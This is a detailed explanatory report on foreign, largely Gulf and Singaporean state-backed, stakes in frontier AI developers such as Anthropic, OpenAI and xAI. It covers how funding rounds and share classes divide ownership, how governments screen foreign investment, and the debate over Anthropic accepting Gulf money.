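# Foreign investors in frontier AI companies and how governments screen them

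## What does it mean for an AI company to have foreign owners?

A company has foreign owners when people, firms or governments outside its home country hold its shares. The owner could be a saver with ten shares of a listed company or a state that buys the whole business. A common case among frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, is a minority stake held by an investor that a foreign state owns or backs. Investors of this kind from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore have all bought such stakes. How much that matters depends on what the investor gets with the shares and who owns or backs the investor, and the size of the stake is a poor guide to either.

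### How a frontier developer raises money

Computing has made the sums very large. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, had $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Over the same six months it spent $2.4 billion serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It has also promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. By comparison, *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts all private AI investment in the United States in 2025 at $285.9 billion.

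*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that AI developers are fragile because they depend on investors' continued confidence. Anthropic, at least, appears to be in better financial health. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Its longer-term risk is that it must pay for much of its computing even if its customers leave, and many can do so with little or no notice. It therefore raises money well ahead of need from investors with large amounts of capital, including foreign states.

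A private company raises this money in funding rounds. The SEC (2024), the American securities regulator, defines a round in its staff glossary as a sale to investors on the same or similar terms within a set period. The first is usually a "seed" round, and later ones are usually named by letter, starting with Series A; Anthropic reached Series H in May 2026. In each round, the company and the investors agree on a valuation, which determines the share of the company that the money buys. That share also depends on whether the valuation includes the new money. In the SEC's example, $250,000 buys 20% of a company worth $1 million before the investment ("pre-money"), but 25% if the $1 million includes the investment ("post-money").

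New shares leave every existing holder with a smaller percentage, an effect known as dilution. Anthropic's two rounds of 2026 give the arithmetic:

- In February it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, new money included, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) reported. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC and the investment firm Coatue led the round. The new shares came to 30/380, or 7.9% of the company.
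- In May it raised $65 billion at $965 billion, again with the new money included, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). That bought 6.7%.

An investor who held 1% after February and did not invest in the May round would have dropped to about 0.93%, ignoring any shares issued to staff or others in between. The holding would still have grown in value from $3.8 billion to $9 billion. Staying at 1% would have cost another $650 million, and investors often negotiate the right to buy enough of each new round to keep their percentage. A foreign fund's share of a developer can therefore change with each round, so an old figure is probably wrong.

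Some investors become owners through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed conditions. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to such notes gaining value as the company did.

The last step is a stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares without the company's consent. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The sale totaled $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record set in June by SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The closing price of $97.17 and market value of roughly $1.75 trillion imply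 about 18 billion shares, so the offering sold only about 5% of the company. Founders, staff and earlier investors, including foreign ones, kept the rest.

### Four things that "ownership" runs together

"The fund owns 5% of the company" sounds like one fact. It can refer to any of four:

- economic share: the claim on profits, and on the price if someone buys the company
- votes: a say in electing directors and approving major decisions
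- contractual rights: whatever the investor bargained for, such as a board seat or a veto over a sale
- access to information: accounts and board papers, or technical material such as model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model

An ordinary share carries both a financial stake in the company and a vote. Investors in funding rounds usually get preferred stock, which, according to the SEC, may come with payment ahead of other shareholders if the company is sold, dividends, protection against dilution, and limited votes, for instance to elect particular directors or approve major transactions. Lawyers can separate all of these rights and assign them to different investors.

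Tamarack, an invented American developer, has 100 shares. The founders hold 20 shares, which carry ten votes each. A foreign sovereign fund holds 30 shares with no votes. The other 50 shares carry one vote each.

| Holder | Economic share | Votes | Contractual rights | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 20% | 80% | Run the company | Everything |
| Foreign sovereign fund | 30% | 0% | None | Yearly accounts |
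| Foreign cloud company | 4% | 1.6% | Veto over any sale of Tamarack | Yearly accounts |
| Foreign chip maker | 1% | 0.4% | None | Model weights, to tune its chips |
| American investors and staff | 45% | 18% | None | Yearly accounts |

The sovereign fund has by far the most money in Tamarack of any foreign owner. Its stake is passive, meaning that it earns a financial return but cannot elect a director, stop a decision or see the technology. The cloud company, with 4%, can prevent Tamarack from merging with a rival. A news report on Tamarack's owners might well leave out the chip maker, but it is the only foreign owner from which another government could obtain the model.

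Anthropic divides economic rights, votes and board control among different classes of shares. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, a single Class F share gives a company of the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no economic rights. Class T shares, also without economic rights, let a trust elect the majority of the board. Class N shares, held mostly by strategic business partners, have the same economic rights as the Class A shares that the public buys, but no votes except where the law requires them. A foreign investor could therefore buy every Class A share on the market and still lose any general vote on which the founders opposed it.

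Economists and officials make a related distinction between direct investment, which gives the investor effective participation in or control of a company, and portfolio investment, in which the investor buys shares and stays out of management. The Council of the EU's *Foreign direct investment screening explained* uses this distinction. Under it, Tamarack's sovereign fund is a portfolio investor with a 30% stake.

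### Who the foreign investor is

A sovereign fund is a state-owned investment fund, usually financed from commodity exports or foreign currency reserves. The Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority, both early investors in xAI, are sovereign funds, as is GIC. Such funds say they invest for returns, and many have signed the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary guidelines on transparency and governance. Abu Dhabi's MGX is only partly a sovereign fund, because it has state backing but also manages outside money.

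State-owned companies run their own businesses as well as investing. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) describes how Humain, an AI venture backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, put $3 billion into xAI. Unlike a pure fund, an investor that builds data centres or sells AI services has a use for the developer's technology, so the access column of the table matters more for this kind of investor.

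Other foreign investors are private firms, such as Prince Alwaleed's Kingdom Holding, another xAI investor. Private ownership offers limited reassurance, because a government may still be able to direct the firm. In *Foreign Acquisitions and National Security*, Moran (2009) considered the Chinese state oil company CNOOC's attempt to buy the American producer Unocal in 2005. He judged that Beijing could have forced CNOOC to follow its orders even if the company had been privatised, so state ownership increased that risk only slightly, if at all.

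Foreign investors can also put money into a fund that someone else runs. Usually a general partner picks the investments, while limited partners supply the money and have little say. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala both put large sums into the $93 billion Vision Fund run by the Japanese firm SoftBank, and start-ups that took Vision Fund money dealt with SoftBank. When the fund is American, a company can have foreign money behind it but list only American shareholders. Foreign partners sometimes have more influence. In 2007 the American firm Bain Capital offered to buy 3Com, a maker of network equipment, in a deal that would have given China's Huawei 16.5% of the shares and three of eleven board seats.

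Some investors hold their shares through a special-purpose vehicle, a company or fund that exists to hold one investment, often for many investors at once. The developer's list of shareholders shows only the vehicle's name. One vehicle can own another, so the beneficial owner, the person or state that ultimately owns or controls the shares, may be several steps away. These structures are common, and most exist for ordinary tax or regulatory reasons. The Council of the EU attributes 34% of the direct investment that non-EU investors held in the EU at the end of 2024 to similar entities, and it ranks the Cayman Islands fourth among the countries the money comes from.

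### Why governments care

The OECD's *Managing security implications of international investment* collects national strategies that mention sabotage of infrastructure (the EU), unlawful transfer of technology (Sweden), foreign interference (Canada) and economic dependence (Lithuania). Foreign ownership of AI companies raises four concerns.

A foreign owner with enough votes, or the right veto, can influence whom a company sells to, how it guards its systems and whether it works for the military. An owner may pose a risk even without formal control. In the 3Com case, Moran thought it implausible that a minority stake would let Huawei dictate sales, but he took more seriously the possibility that ownership and board seats would reveal weak points in security products that the American government itself used. Analysts disagreed about that risk, and Bain withdrew before anyone had settled the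 question. The United States Studies Centre's *Foreign direct investment screening* notes that several governments have since widened their definition of foreign control to include minority stakes, or influence over matters such as senior appointments.

Another risk is that technology leaks to the buyer, which Moran assesses by asking whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. In 1992 Thomson-CSF, which was 58% owned by the French state, tried to buy the missile business of the American company LTV. Rivals offered close equivalents of most of the products, but one interceptor was at least a generation ahead of anything else, so Moran considers the American objections legitimate. When China's Lenovo bought IBM's personal computer business in 2005, more than a dozen firms could make the same machines, so little could leak. A new frontier model looks more like the interceptor, but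 becomes more like the personal computer as competitors catch up.

Foreign investors can gain leverage from a country's dependence on a company they control, or from a company's dependence on their money. In the first case, the company can delay or refuse supplies, or set conditions on them. Moran regards this as a credible threat only where suppliers are few, substitutes are scarce and switching is expensive, and his historical evidence is mixed. Japan's trade ministry once made the American subsidiary of Kyocera withhold advanced ceramics from the Tomahawk missile programme. But during the Gulf War of 1991, when American companies asked Washington to help speed up 91 deliveries, five of the orders were with foreign suppliers, and auditors found no sign that those suppliers or their governments held back. Frontier AI meets the first condition, since few companies make the best models. It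 meets the third less clearly, because many of Anthropic's customers can leave easily. Moran's scheme doesn't cover investors' leverage over the company itself, because he designed it for takeovers. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments may need more money from its investors next year, so it has reason to listen to them even if they have no voting rights.

Finally, a country may lose the firm because a foreign buyer takes it over or because its headquarters and researchers move abroad. Moran cares about competition in the world market, so he thinks selling the last national producer does no harm if plenty of others remain. He would even allow some sales that leave the world with fewer suppliers. In 2000, for example, the Dutch company ASML proposed to buy Silicon Valley Group, a maker of chip-making equipment. The alternative was to rely on a weak domestic firm,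 and the head of Intel urged approval. *Sovereign by necessity?*, by contrast, argues that countries need some AI capability of their own, because they could lose access to frontier models if a foreign government cuts it off or a developer fails commercially. The disagreement is partly a factual one about how many interchangeable suppliers of frontier AI there will be.

### Screening in both directions

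Inbound screening is a government's review of foreign money entering the country for risks to national security. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does this screening. It can examine deals that give a foreigner control and also some smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, as the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) explains. The percentage owned rarely decides a case by itself. The law firm Dechert tells clients in its *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) that the risk depends on how the investor, the target, the technology and the proposed governance rights combine.

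In outbound screening, a government reviews domestic investment abroad to keep it from building up a rival's capabilities. The United States bans some investments in semiconductor, quantum and AI companies in countries it regards as a threat, above all China, and requires investors to report others.

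## Which foreign investors own parts of the leading AI companies?

Foreign states hold shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI through funds and companies that they own or back. Few of these investors publish the size of their stakes. The stakes that outsiders can calculate from public figures are each about 2% of the developer or less. SoftBank, a private-sector Japanese company, has the largest known foreign stake in any of the three, with about 13% of OpenAI.

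| Developer | Foreign investor | Link to a state | Round | Sum | Latest known share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ATIC Third International | Part of Abu Dhabi's Mubadala | FTX share sale, 2024 | About $500 million | About 3% when bought; undisclosed since |
| Anthropic | GIC | Owned by Singapore | Series F, G and H | Over $4.5 billion | About 1.4% |
| Anthropic | MGX | Backed by Abu Dhabi | Earlier stake, Series G and H, listing | Undisclosed | At least 1.5%, perhaps 2% (estimate) |
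| Anthropic | QIA | Owned by Qatar | Series H and earlier | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Temasek | Owned by Singapore | Series H | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | SoftBank | None | Several, to 2026 | $64.6 billion, including commitments | About 13% |
| OpenAI | MGX | Backed by Abu Dhabi | Several, to 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | Humain | Backed by Saudi Arabia's PIF | Series E | $3 billion | About 0.25% of SpaceX (estimate) |
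| xAI (now SpaceX) | MGX | Backed by Abu Dhabi | Series E | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | QIA | Owned by Qatar | Series C | Part of $6 billion | Undisclosed |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | Oman Investment Authority | Owned by Oman | Series C | Part of $6 billion | Undisclosed |
| xAI (now SpaceX) | Kingdom Holding | PIF owns about 17% | Series C | Part of $6 billion | Undisclosed |
| Mistral | ASML | None | Series C, 2025 | €1.3 billion | About 11% in 2025 |

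### Anthropic

Abu Dhabi bought its first large holding from the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in November 2022, and its estate held roughly 8% of the company. In March 2024, the estate sold about two-thirds of its shares for $884 million, which Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* incorrectly gives as the price of the whole stake. The main buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which belongs to the sovereign fund Mubadala. It paid about $500 million for what was then roughly 3% of Anthropic. The estate sold the rest of its shares a few months later for about $450 million. It is not publicly clear whether ATIC still has its shares or passed them to MGX, which Mubadala helped to found in 2024.

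Anthropic at first refused Gulf money but later changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). By 2026, sovereign funds were among its main backers. Singapore's GIC first invested in September 2025, when Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, and then co-led both of the 2026 rounds. GIC put more than $4.5 billion into the three rounds, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026), or about 4% of the $108 billion Anthropic raised in them.

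The title "co-lead" can overstate an investor's role. The May round had four lead investors, all American, and the announcement published by GIC (2026) lists six co-leads after them. It lists MGX, a co-lead in February, among the other "significant investors", along with Singapore's second state investor, Temasek. QIA also invested more that month, as Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported. Several foreign investors in the round were private, including the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK hynix, the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford and Canada's Brookfield. Of the $65 billion, $15 billion came from large cloud companies that had already promised it.

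The public offering in Anthropic's November 19 listing grew from the $81.3 billion first announced to about $93.5 billion after the banks running the sale took up an option on extra shares, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately at the same price of $83 a share. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists them as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. TSMC Partners, the only foreign buyer of the seven, is an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, in which Taiwan's government owns about 6%. MGX added to its stake through the public offering.

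Press reports on the listing value Anthropic at anywhere from $1.1 trillion to $1.8 trillion, and share price movements explain only part of the gap. The lower figures count existing shares, while the higher, "fully diluted" figures also count shares that may exist later, for instance when staff awards vest or lenders convert their notes. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus as showing that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6% of the company, which means about 13.3 billion shares existed. The fully diluted count is about 18 billion.

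GIC's stake in Anthropic was worth about $15 billion at the offering price. Its roughly 180 million shares were 1.4% of existing shares but 1% of the fully diluted total. The fully diluted figure matches the "about 1%" that unnamed insiders gave the Chinese financial press in October (金融界, *造富盛宴临近兑现*, 2026). All other Anthropic percentages here use existing shares, as the prospectus does.

MGX has not published the size of its stake or what it paid for it. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, and *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) repeats the $20 billion figure. An unrealised gain is the current value of the shares minus their cost, so the stake must have been worth more than $20 billion. MGX therefore held at least about 206 million shares, or 1.5% of the company.

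A better estimate of MGX's stake depends on what it paid. By the same close, GIC's holding had grown to at most 3.9 times the amount invested. If MGX did as well, its shares were worth about $27 billion, or 2% of Anthropic. The true figure could be quite a bit higher or lower, because MGX already held some shares before the February round, at a cost it has not published, and bought others as late as the listing. The gain was also only on paper, and Anthropic's fall to $88.91 at the next day's close would have reduced it by at least $1.7 billion.

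### OpenAI

OpenAI is still privately held and has no prospectus listing its large shareholders, so public information about them depends on what investors choose to disclose. Its last big funding round, in early 2026, raised $122 billion. At the resulting valuation of $852 billion, the new shares made up 14.3% of the company.

The clearest case is SoftBank, which told its shareholders in February 2026 that another $30 billion would bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion and its holding to about 13%. The shares are in SoftBank's second Vision Fund, which SoftBank finances itself. Saudi and Abu Dhabi state funds backed the first Vision Fund but don't appear to have financed the OpenAI stake.

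MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round. Varghese describes this as its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, so it has invested at least six times. Neither company has disclosed the sums or the percentage, and this is probably the largest sovereign stake in a frontier developer about which so little is public. At the latest round's price, $1 billion bought 0.12% of OpenAI, and a 5% stake would have cost $43 billion, more than a third of the whole round. A holding below 5% therefore seems more likely, although $1 billion bought several times as much in 2024, when OpenAI was worth less than a fifth of its present value.

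### xAI and SpaceX

QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding invested in xAI's $6 billion Series C round in December 2024. MGX and Humain invested in its $20 billion Series E round, shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX in February 2026. Humain supplied $3 billion, or 15% of the Series E round. Hancock reports that Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, and that its shares then converted into SpaceX stock. Humain's percentage stake is not public, but it can be estimated in three steps.

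1. *The round.* Press reports valued xAI at about $230 billion. If that includes the new money, Humain's $3 billion bought 3/230, or 1.3% of xAI.
2. *The merger.* The terms valued xAI at $250 billion within a combined company worth $1.25 trillion, so xAI's shareholders received 20% of the whole. Humain's portion was 1.3% of that 20%, or 0.26% of SpaceX, worth about $3.3 billion.
3. *The listing.* In June SpaceX raised $75 billion at about $1.77 trillion. If all of those shares were new and the valuation includes them, they made up 4.2% of the company and reduced Humain to 0.25%, worth about $4.4 billion.

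Humain's percentage stake fell by four-fifths, while the value of its investment rose by almost half. If the $230 billion valuation excluded the $20 billion of new money, the last figure changes only slightly, to 0.23%. The estimate leaves out any other shares that SpaceX issued in the meantime and assumes that Humain has not sold any of its own.

The other Gulf investors in xAI also received less than a fifth of SpaceX in the merger, because all of xAI's owners, including its founder Elon Musk, split a fifth between them. Some foreign shareholders came in through SpaceX rather than xAI. International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi, both from Abu Dhabi, invested in SpaceX in 2022, and press investigations have found Chinese money there too, held through offshore vehicles.

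### Mistral and other developers outside the United States

Foreign investors own much larger shares of some developers elsewhere. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, was the biggest shareholder in Mistral, the leading French developer, after Mistral's September 2025 funding round. ASML invested €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised, at a valuation of €11.7 billion, for a stake of about 11%. American investors have also backed Mistral, including Nvidia and the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Lightspeed and General Catalyst, but their percentages are undisclosed. MGX, Mistral and the French state bank Bpifrance plan data centres of up to 3 gigawatts, to which Mistral will have priority access. This gives MGX an interest in computers Mistral will rely on, without MGX needing to own any Mistral shares.

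Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, is based in London but entirely American-owned. Google bought the original British company in 2014. Gulf and Singaporean investors hold far smaller stakes in American developers.

Chinese developers have also taken Gulf money. In 2024, Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, joined a round of about $400 million for the Beijing developer Zhipu. Saudi Arabia has put far more state money into the American developer xAI, through Humain.

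### MGX's stakes in three rivals

MGX, based in Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is the only foreign state-backed investor known to own shares in all three of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Qatar Investment Authority owns shares in two of them. Semafor concludes that the UAE had more private exposure to the AI race than any other Gulf state.

Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments from investors, so part of any profit it makes on an AI developer may go to them rather than to Abu Dhabi.

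The firm also owns parts of related companies. It and its partners have bought the American data centre operator Aligned. It has also invested in Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications on their own data, and in Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug design company. Varghese reports that at a board meeting in October 2026, the directors reviewed revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to list their shares.

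American investors in this industry commonly own stakes in competing companies too. Amazon owns more of Anthropic than anyone else and has committed up to $50 billion to OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both.

### How the foreign states compare with the largest owners

Anthropic's ownership record is the most complete. At the offering price of $83, before the banks' extra shares:

| Holder | Share of Anthropic | Value | Basis |
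|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion | Final prospectus |
| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion | Final prospectus |
| Seven co-founders together | About 12.6% | $139 billion | Calculated from their share counts |
| MGX | Perhaps 2% | $23 billion | Estimate from its reported gain |
| GIC | About 1.4% | $15 billion | Calculated from its reported value |
| Microsoft, Nvidia, QIA, Temasek | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | |

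GIC and MGX together own between 3% and 4% of Anthropic. Even if QIA, Temasek and Mubadala together owned as much again, the five funds would have only about half of Amazon's stake. GIC's and MGX's stakes look closer in size to those of Anthropic's larger venture investors. Sequoia paid $3 billion for about 1%, Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each own less than 2%, and no venture firm owns more than 5%.

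Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, roughly four times as much as GIC, but its shares are worth nearly eleven times as much, largely because it began investing in 2023, when Anthropic's valuation was lower. Amazon also holds notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted all of them, though a cap in their terms prevents that for now. Google paid about $10 billion for its part of the private sale and, in exchange, reduced the later financing it had promised Anthropic by the same amount.

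Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic carry no ordinary voting rights. In November 2025, Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Neither investor's resulting ownership percentage is public.

Two American shareholders, Microsoft and OpenAI's own nonprofit foundation, own more of OpenAI than Japan's SoftBank does. Microsoft had about 27% and the foundation about 26% after the company reorganised in October 2025. The $122 billion round would have cut these stakes to roughly 23% and 22%, not counting anything either one bought in it. SoftBank's 13% is far larger than any stake a foreign state is known to have in Anthropic.

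## Why do AI companies take Gulf money, and does it buy influence?

AI companies take Gulf money because there is a lot of it and their rivals take it too. The Gulf states hope for profits, advanced chips, goodwill in Washington, and economies that depend less on oil. A stake of around 2% carries few votes, if any, but a company may still try to please an investor whose money it expects to need again. Anthropic has little need for more Gulf money today, while OpenAI may need it more. No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has changed a frontier developer's decisions, although outsiders might well not notice if one had.

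### Amodei's case for taking the money

When FTX's bankruptcy estate was selling its Anthropic shares in March 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, PYMNTS's *FTX's Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors* reported. The founders could reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, yet the largest block went to Abu Dhabi, so Anthropic's objection seems to have been to Saudi money in particular. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

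In July 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published extracts in *Leaked Memo* (2025).

Amodei estimated that $100 billion or more in capital was available in the Middle East, and thought it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without that money (quoted in Kurko, 2025, *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*). Anthropic's next funding round, in September 2025, raised $13 billion from all investors combined. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) describes Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, as a "significant" investor in that round.

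With hindsight, Anthropic probably needed Gulf money less than Amodei expected. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was discussing "hundreds of millions of dollars" for the February 2026 round. Even $900 million would have been 3% of the $30 billion Anthropic raised in that round. If MGX owns about 2% of the company and has gained $20 billion, it paid roughly $7 billion for its shares, equivalent to 5% of all the money Anthropic had raised before its listing. Still, Amodei could not have known in mid-2025 how eager other investors would become, and an extra bidder can also raise the price other investors pay.

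He also argued that refusing Gulf money when its rivals did not would hurt Anthropic and achieve little. He blamed the United States for failing to stop a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained by drawing closer to the region. Kurko notes that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had accompanied President Trump to the Gulf that May, while Anthropic was absent. If every rival takes the money, a company that refuses it has fewer chips, and the Gulf states still own shares in its rivals.

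This is a collective action problem, and Amodei's reasoning seems sound as far as it goes, but it would justify copying almost anything a rival does. OpenAI was helping to build a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi, so the same logic would let Anthropic build one too. Amodei rejected that because he considered it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware, according to Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*. His position therefore depends on keeping an investor's money separate from the technology.

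He proposed to do so by accepting only "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial" investments, which would give the funds a return without leverage over the company. He was also willing to sell Claude to customers in the region, so long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its rules on acceptable use. He conceded that the Gulf's rulers would profit, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

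Amodei acknowledged that, even under his plan, investors who might put money into later rounds would have "some soft power", because Anthropic would find it harder to refuse their other requests. He also worried that the company might have to agree to some of those requests to get the largest sums. Denying investors votes and technical information by contract does not remove this pressure, because executives may still want their money in the next round.

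### The charge of hypocrisy

Critics, including The Decoder in *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, compared the memo with Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which he wrote that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) was the most detailed attack and came after MGX had joined both 2026 rounds. It pointed out that Anthropic had just published a policy paper that warned about authoritarian governments, above all China's, but did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company.

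Comparing the UAE with China is uncomfortable for Anthropic. The UAE bans political parties, and the research group Freedom House scores it 18 out of 100 for freedom. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, also chairs the AI company G42, and researchers have linked him to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government used for surveillance. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism look cynical. Anthropic declined to comment.

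Amodei had already conceded part of this criticism, that Anthropic takes money from the kind of government it warns about. It is harder to show that the warnings are insincere, because he repeated his objection to Gulf data centres in a private message to staff, where he had less reason to pretend. The change since 2024 is more awkward, because Anthropic's need for capital had grown but the national security risk had not obviously shrunk. However, no Saudi fund is among its known investors, so Anthropic may never have dropped its original refusal of Saudi money.

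### What the Gulf states want

The funds' first motive is profit. Their record in technology was poor for years because SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which they had backed, lost heavily on companies such as the office-rental firm WeWork. Deloitte's *Gulf SWFs look to AI investments in diversification, competitiveness push* (SWF stands for sovereign wealth fund) cites estimates that the Vision Fund had lost money overall. The funds nevertheless bet that a few AI developers would come to dominate, as a few social media companies had, and MGX's $20 billion paper gain on Anthropic suggests the bet is working.

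The outside investors in MGX's fund include global pension funds, according to *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026). Foreign pension funds have no reason to accept lower returns for the sake of Emirati foreign policy, which limits how far MGX can put politics ahead of profit, at least with this money. MGX can still make investments that serve both.

A second aim is to build an economy that can outlast oil. Saudi Arabia wants AI to contribute 12% of its GDP by the end of the decade, and the UAE wants 40% by 2031. The Saudi target is close to the consultancy PwC's forecast of 12.4% in 2030, quoted in Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). PwC expects only 13.6% for the UAE, about a third of the government's target. Shares in a San Francisco company do little to close such a gap, because they give the state another source of income but few jobs or skills.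 *Nvidia in the Gulf* argues that decades of Gulf investment in Silicon Valley brought little technology back to the region.

This is why the Gulf states also want chips and data centres on their own soil, for which they need American export licences. On the day Trump arrived in Riyadh in May 2025, he scrapped the Biden administration's planned worldwide limits on chip exports. The agreements that followed promised a great deal:

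- Saudi Arabia's Humain could buy 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, then its most advanced, and the Saudis pledged to invest up to $1 trillion in the United States.
- The UAE reached a preliminary agreement to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Phenomenal World assigns them all to G42, but Reuters reported at the time that G42 would get a fifth and American companies operating in the UAE the rest. Emirati investors had already promised $1.4 trillion for the United States over ten years.

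In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Saudi Arabia and tens of thousands for G42. The first shipment for Abu Dhabi's new AI campus did not arrive until May 2026, a year after the agreement.

The campus is the centrepiece of a partnership that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". It was originally planned as a single 5-gigawatt site, the largest AI deployment outside the United States. One gigawatt of that is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Hancock reports a cost of around $30 billion and says the first 200 megawatts are due to start running before the end of 2026.

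Owning shares in a developer may indirectly help an investor get an export licence for chips, but it does not entitle the investor to one. A government that finances American AI companies and rents computers to them gives those companies a reason to lobby for its access to chips. It also looks more like a partner to American officials, particularly after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment, which cleared the way for Microsoft to invest in G42.

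Phenomenal World considers this standing in Washington the Gulf monarchies' deepest motive, and compares their AI investment to protection money. By its account, they support an industry central to the American economy and expect the United States to help keep them in power. Saudi Arabia's chip licences, for example, came just after a defence agreement that included F-35 fighters. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a fund that only wanted good returns would also have bought American AI shares.

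Shortly before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency firm run by the Trump and Witkoff families. MGX later used the firm's dollar-pegged cryptocurrency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. The New York Times investigated the deals in September 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded them for chips. Still, their timing makes it hard to tell how much of the UAE's success in Washington came from its stakes in AI companies.

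### What the Iran war changed

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, made the Gulf a riskier place for AI hardware. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, and named the Abu Dhabi campus as a target. In September, six people familiar with the UAE's data centre plans told Reuters that the country was revising them (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Instead of one ten-square-mile campus, the UAE now intends to build smaller, hardened sites some distance apart (Stan, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, 2026).

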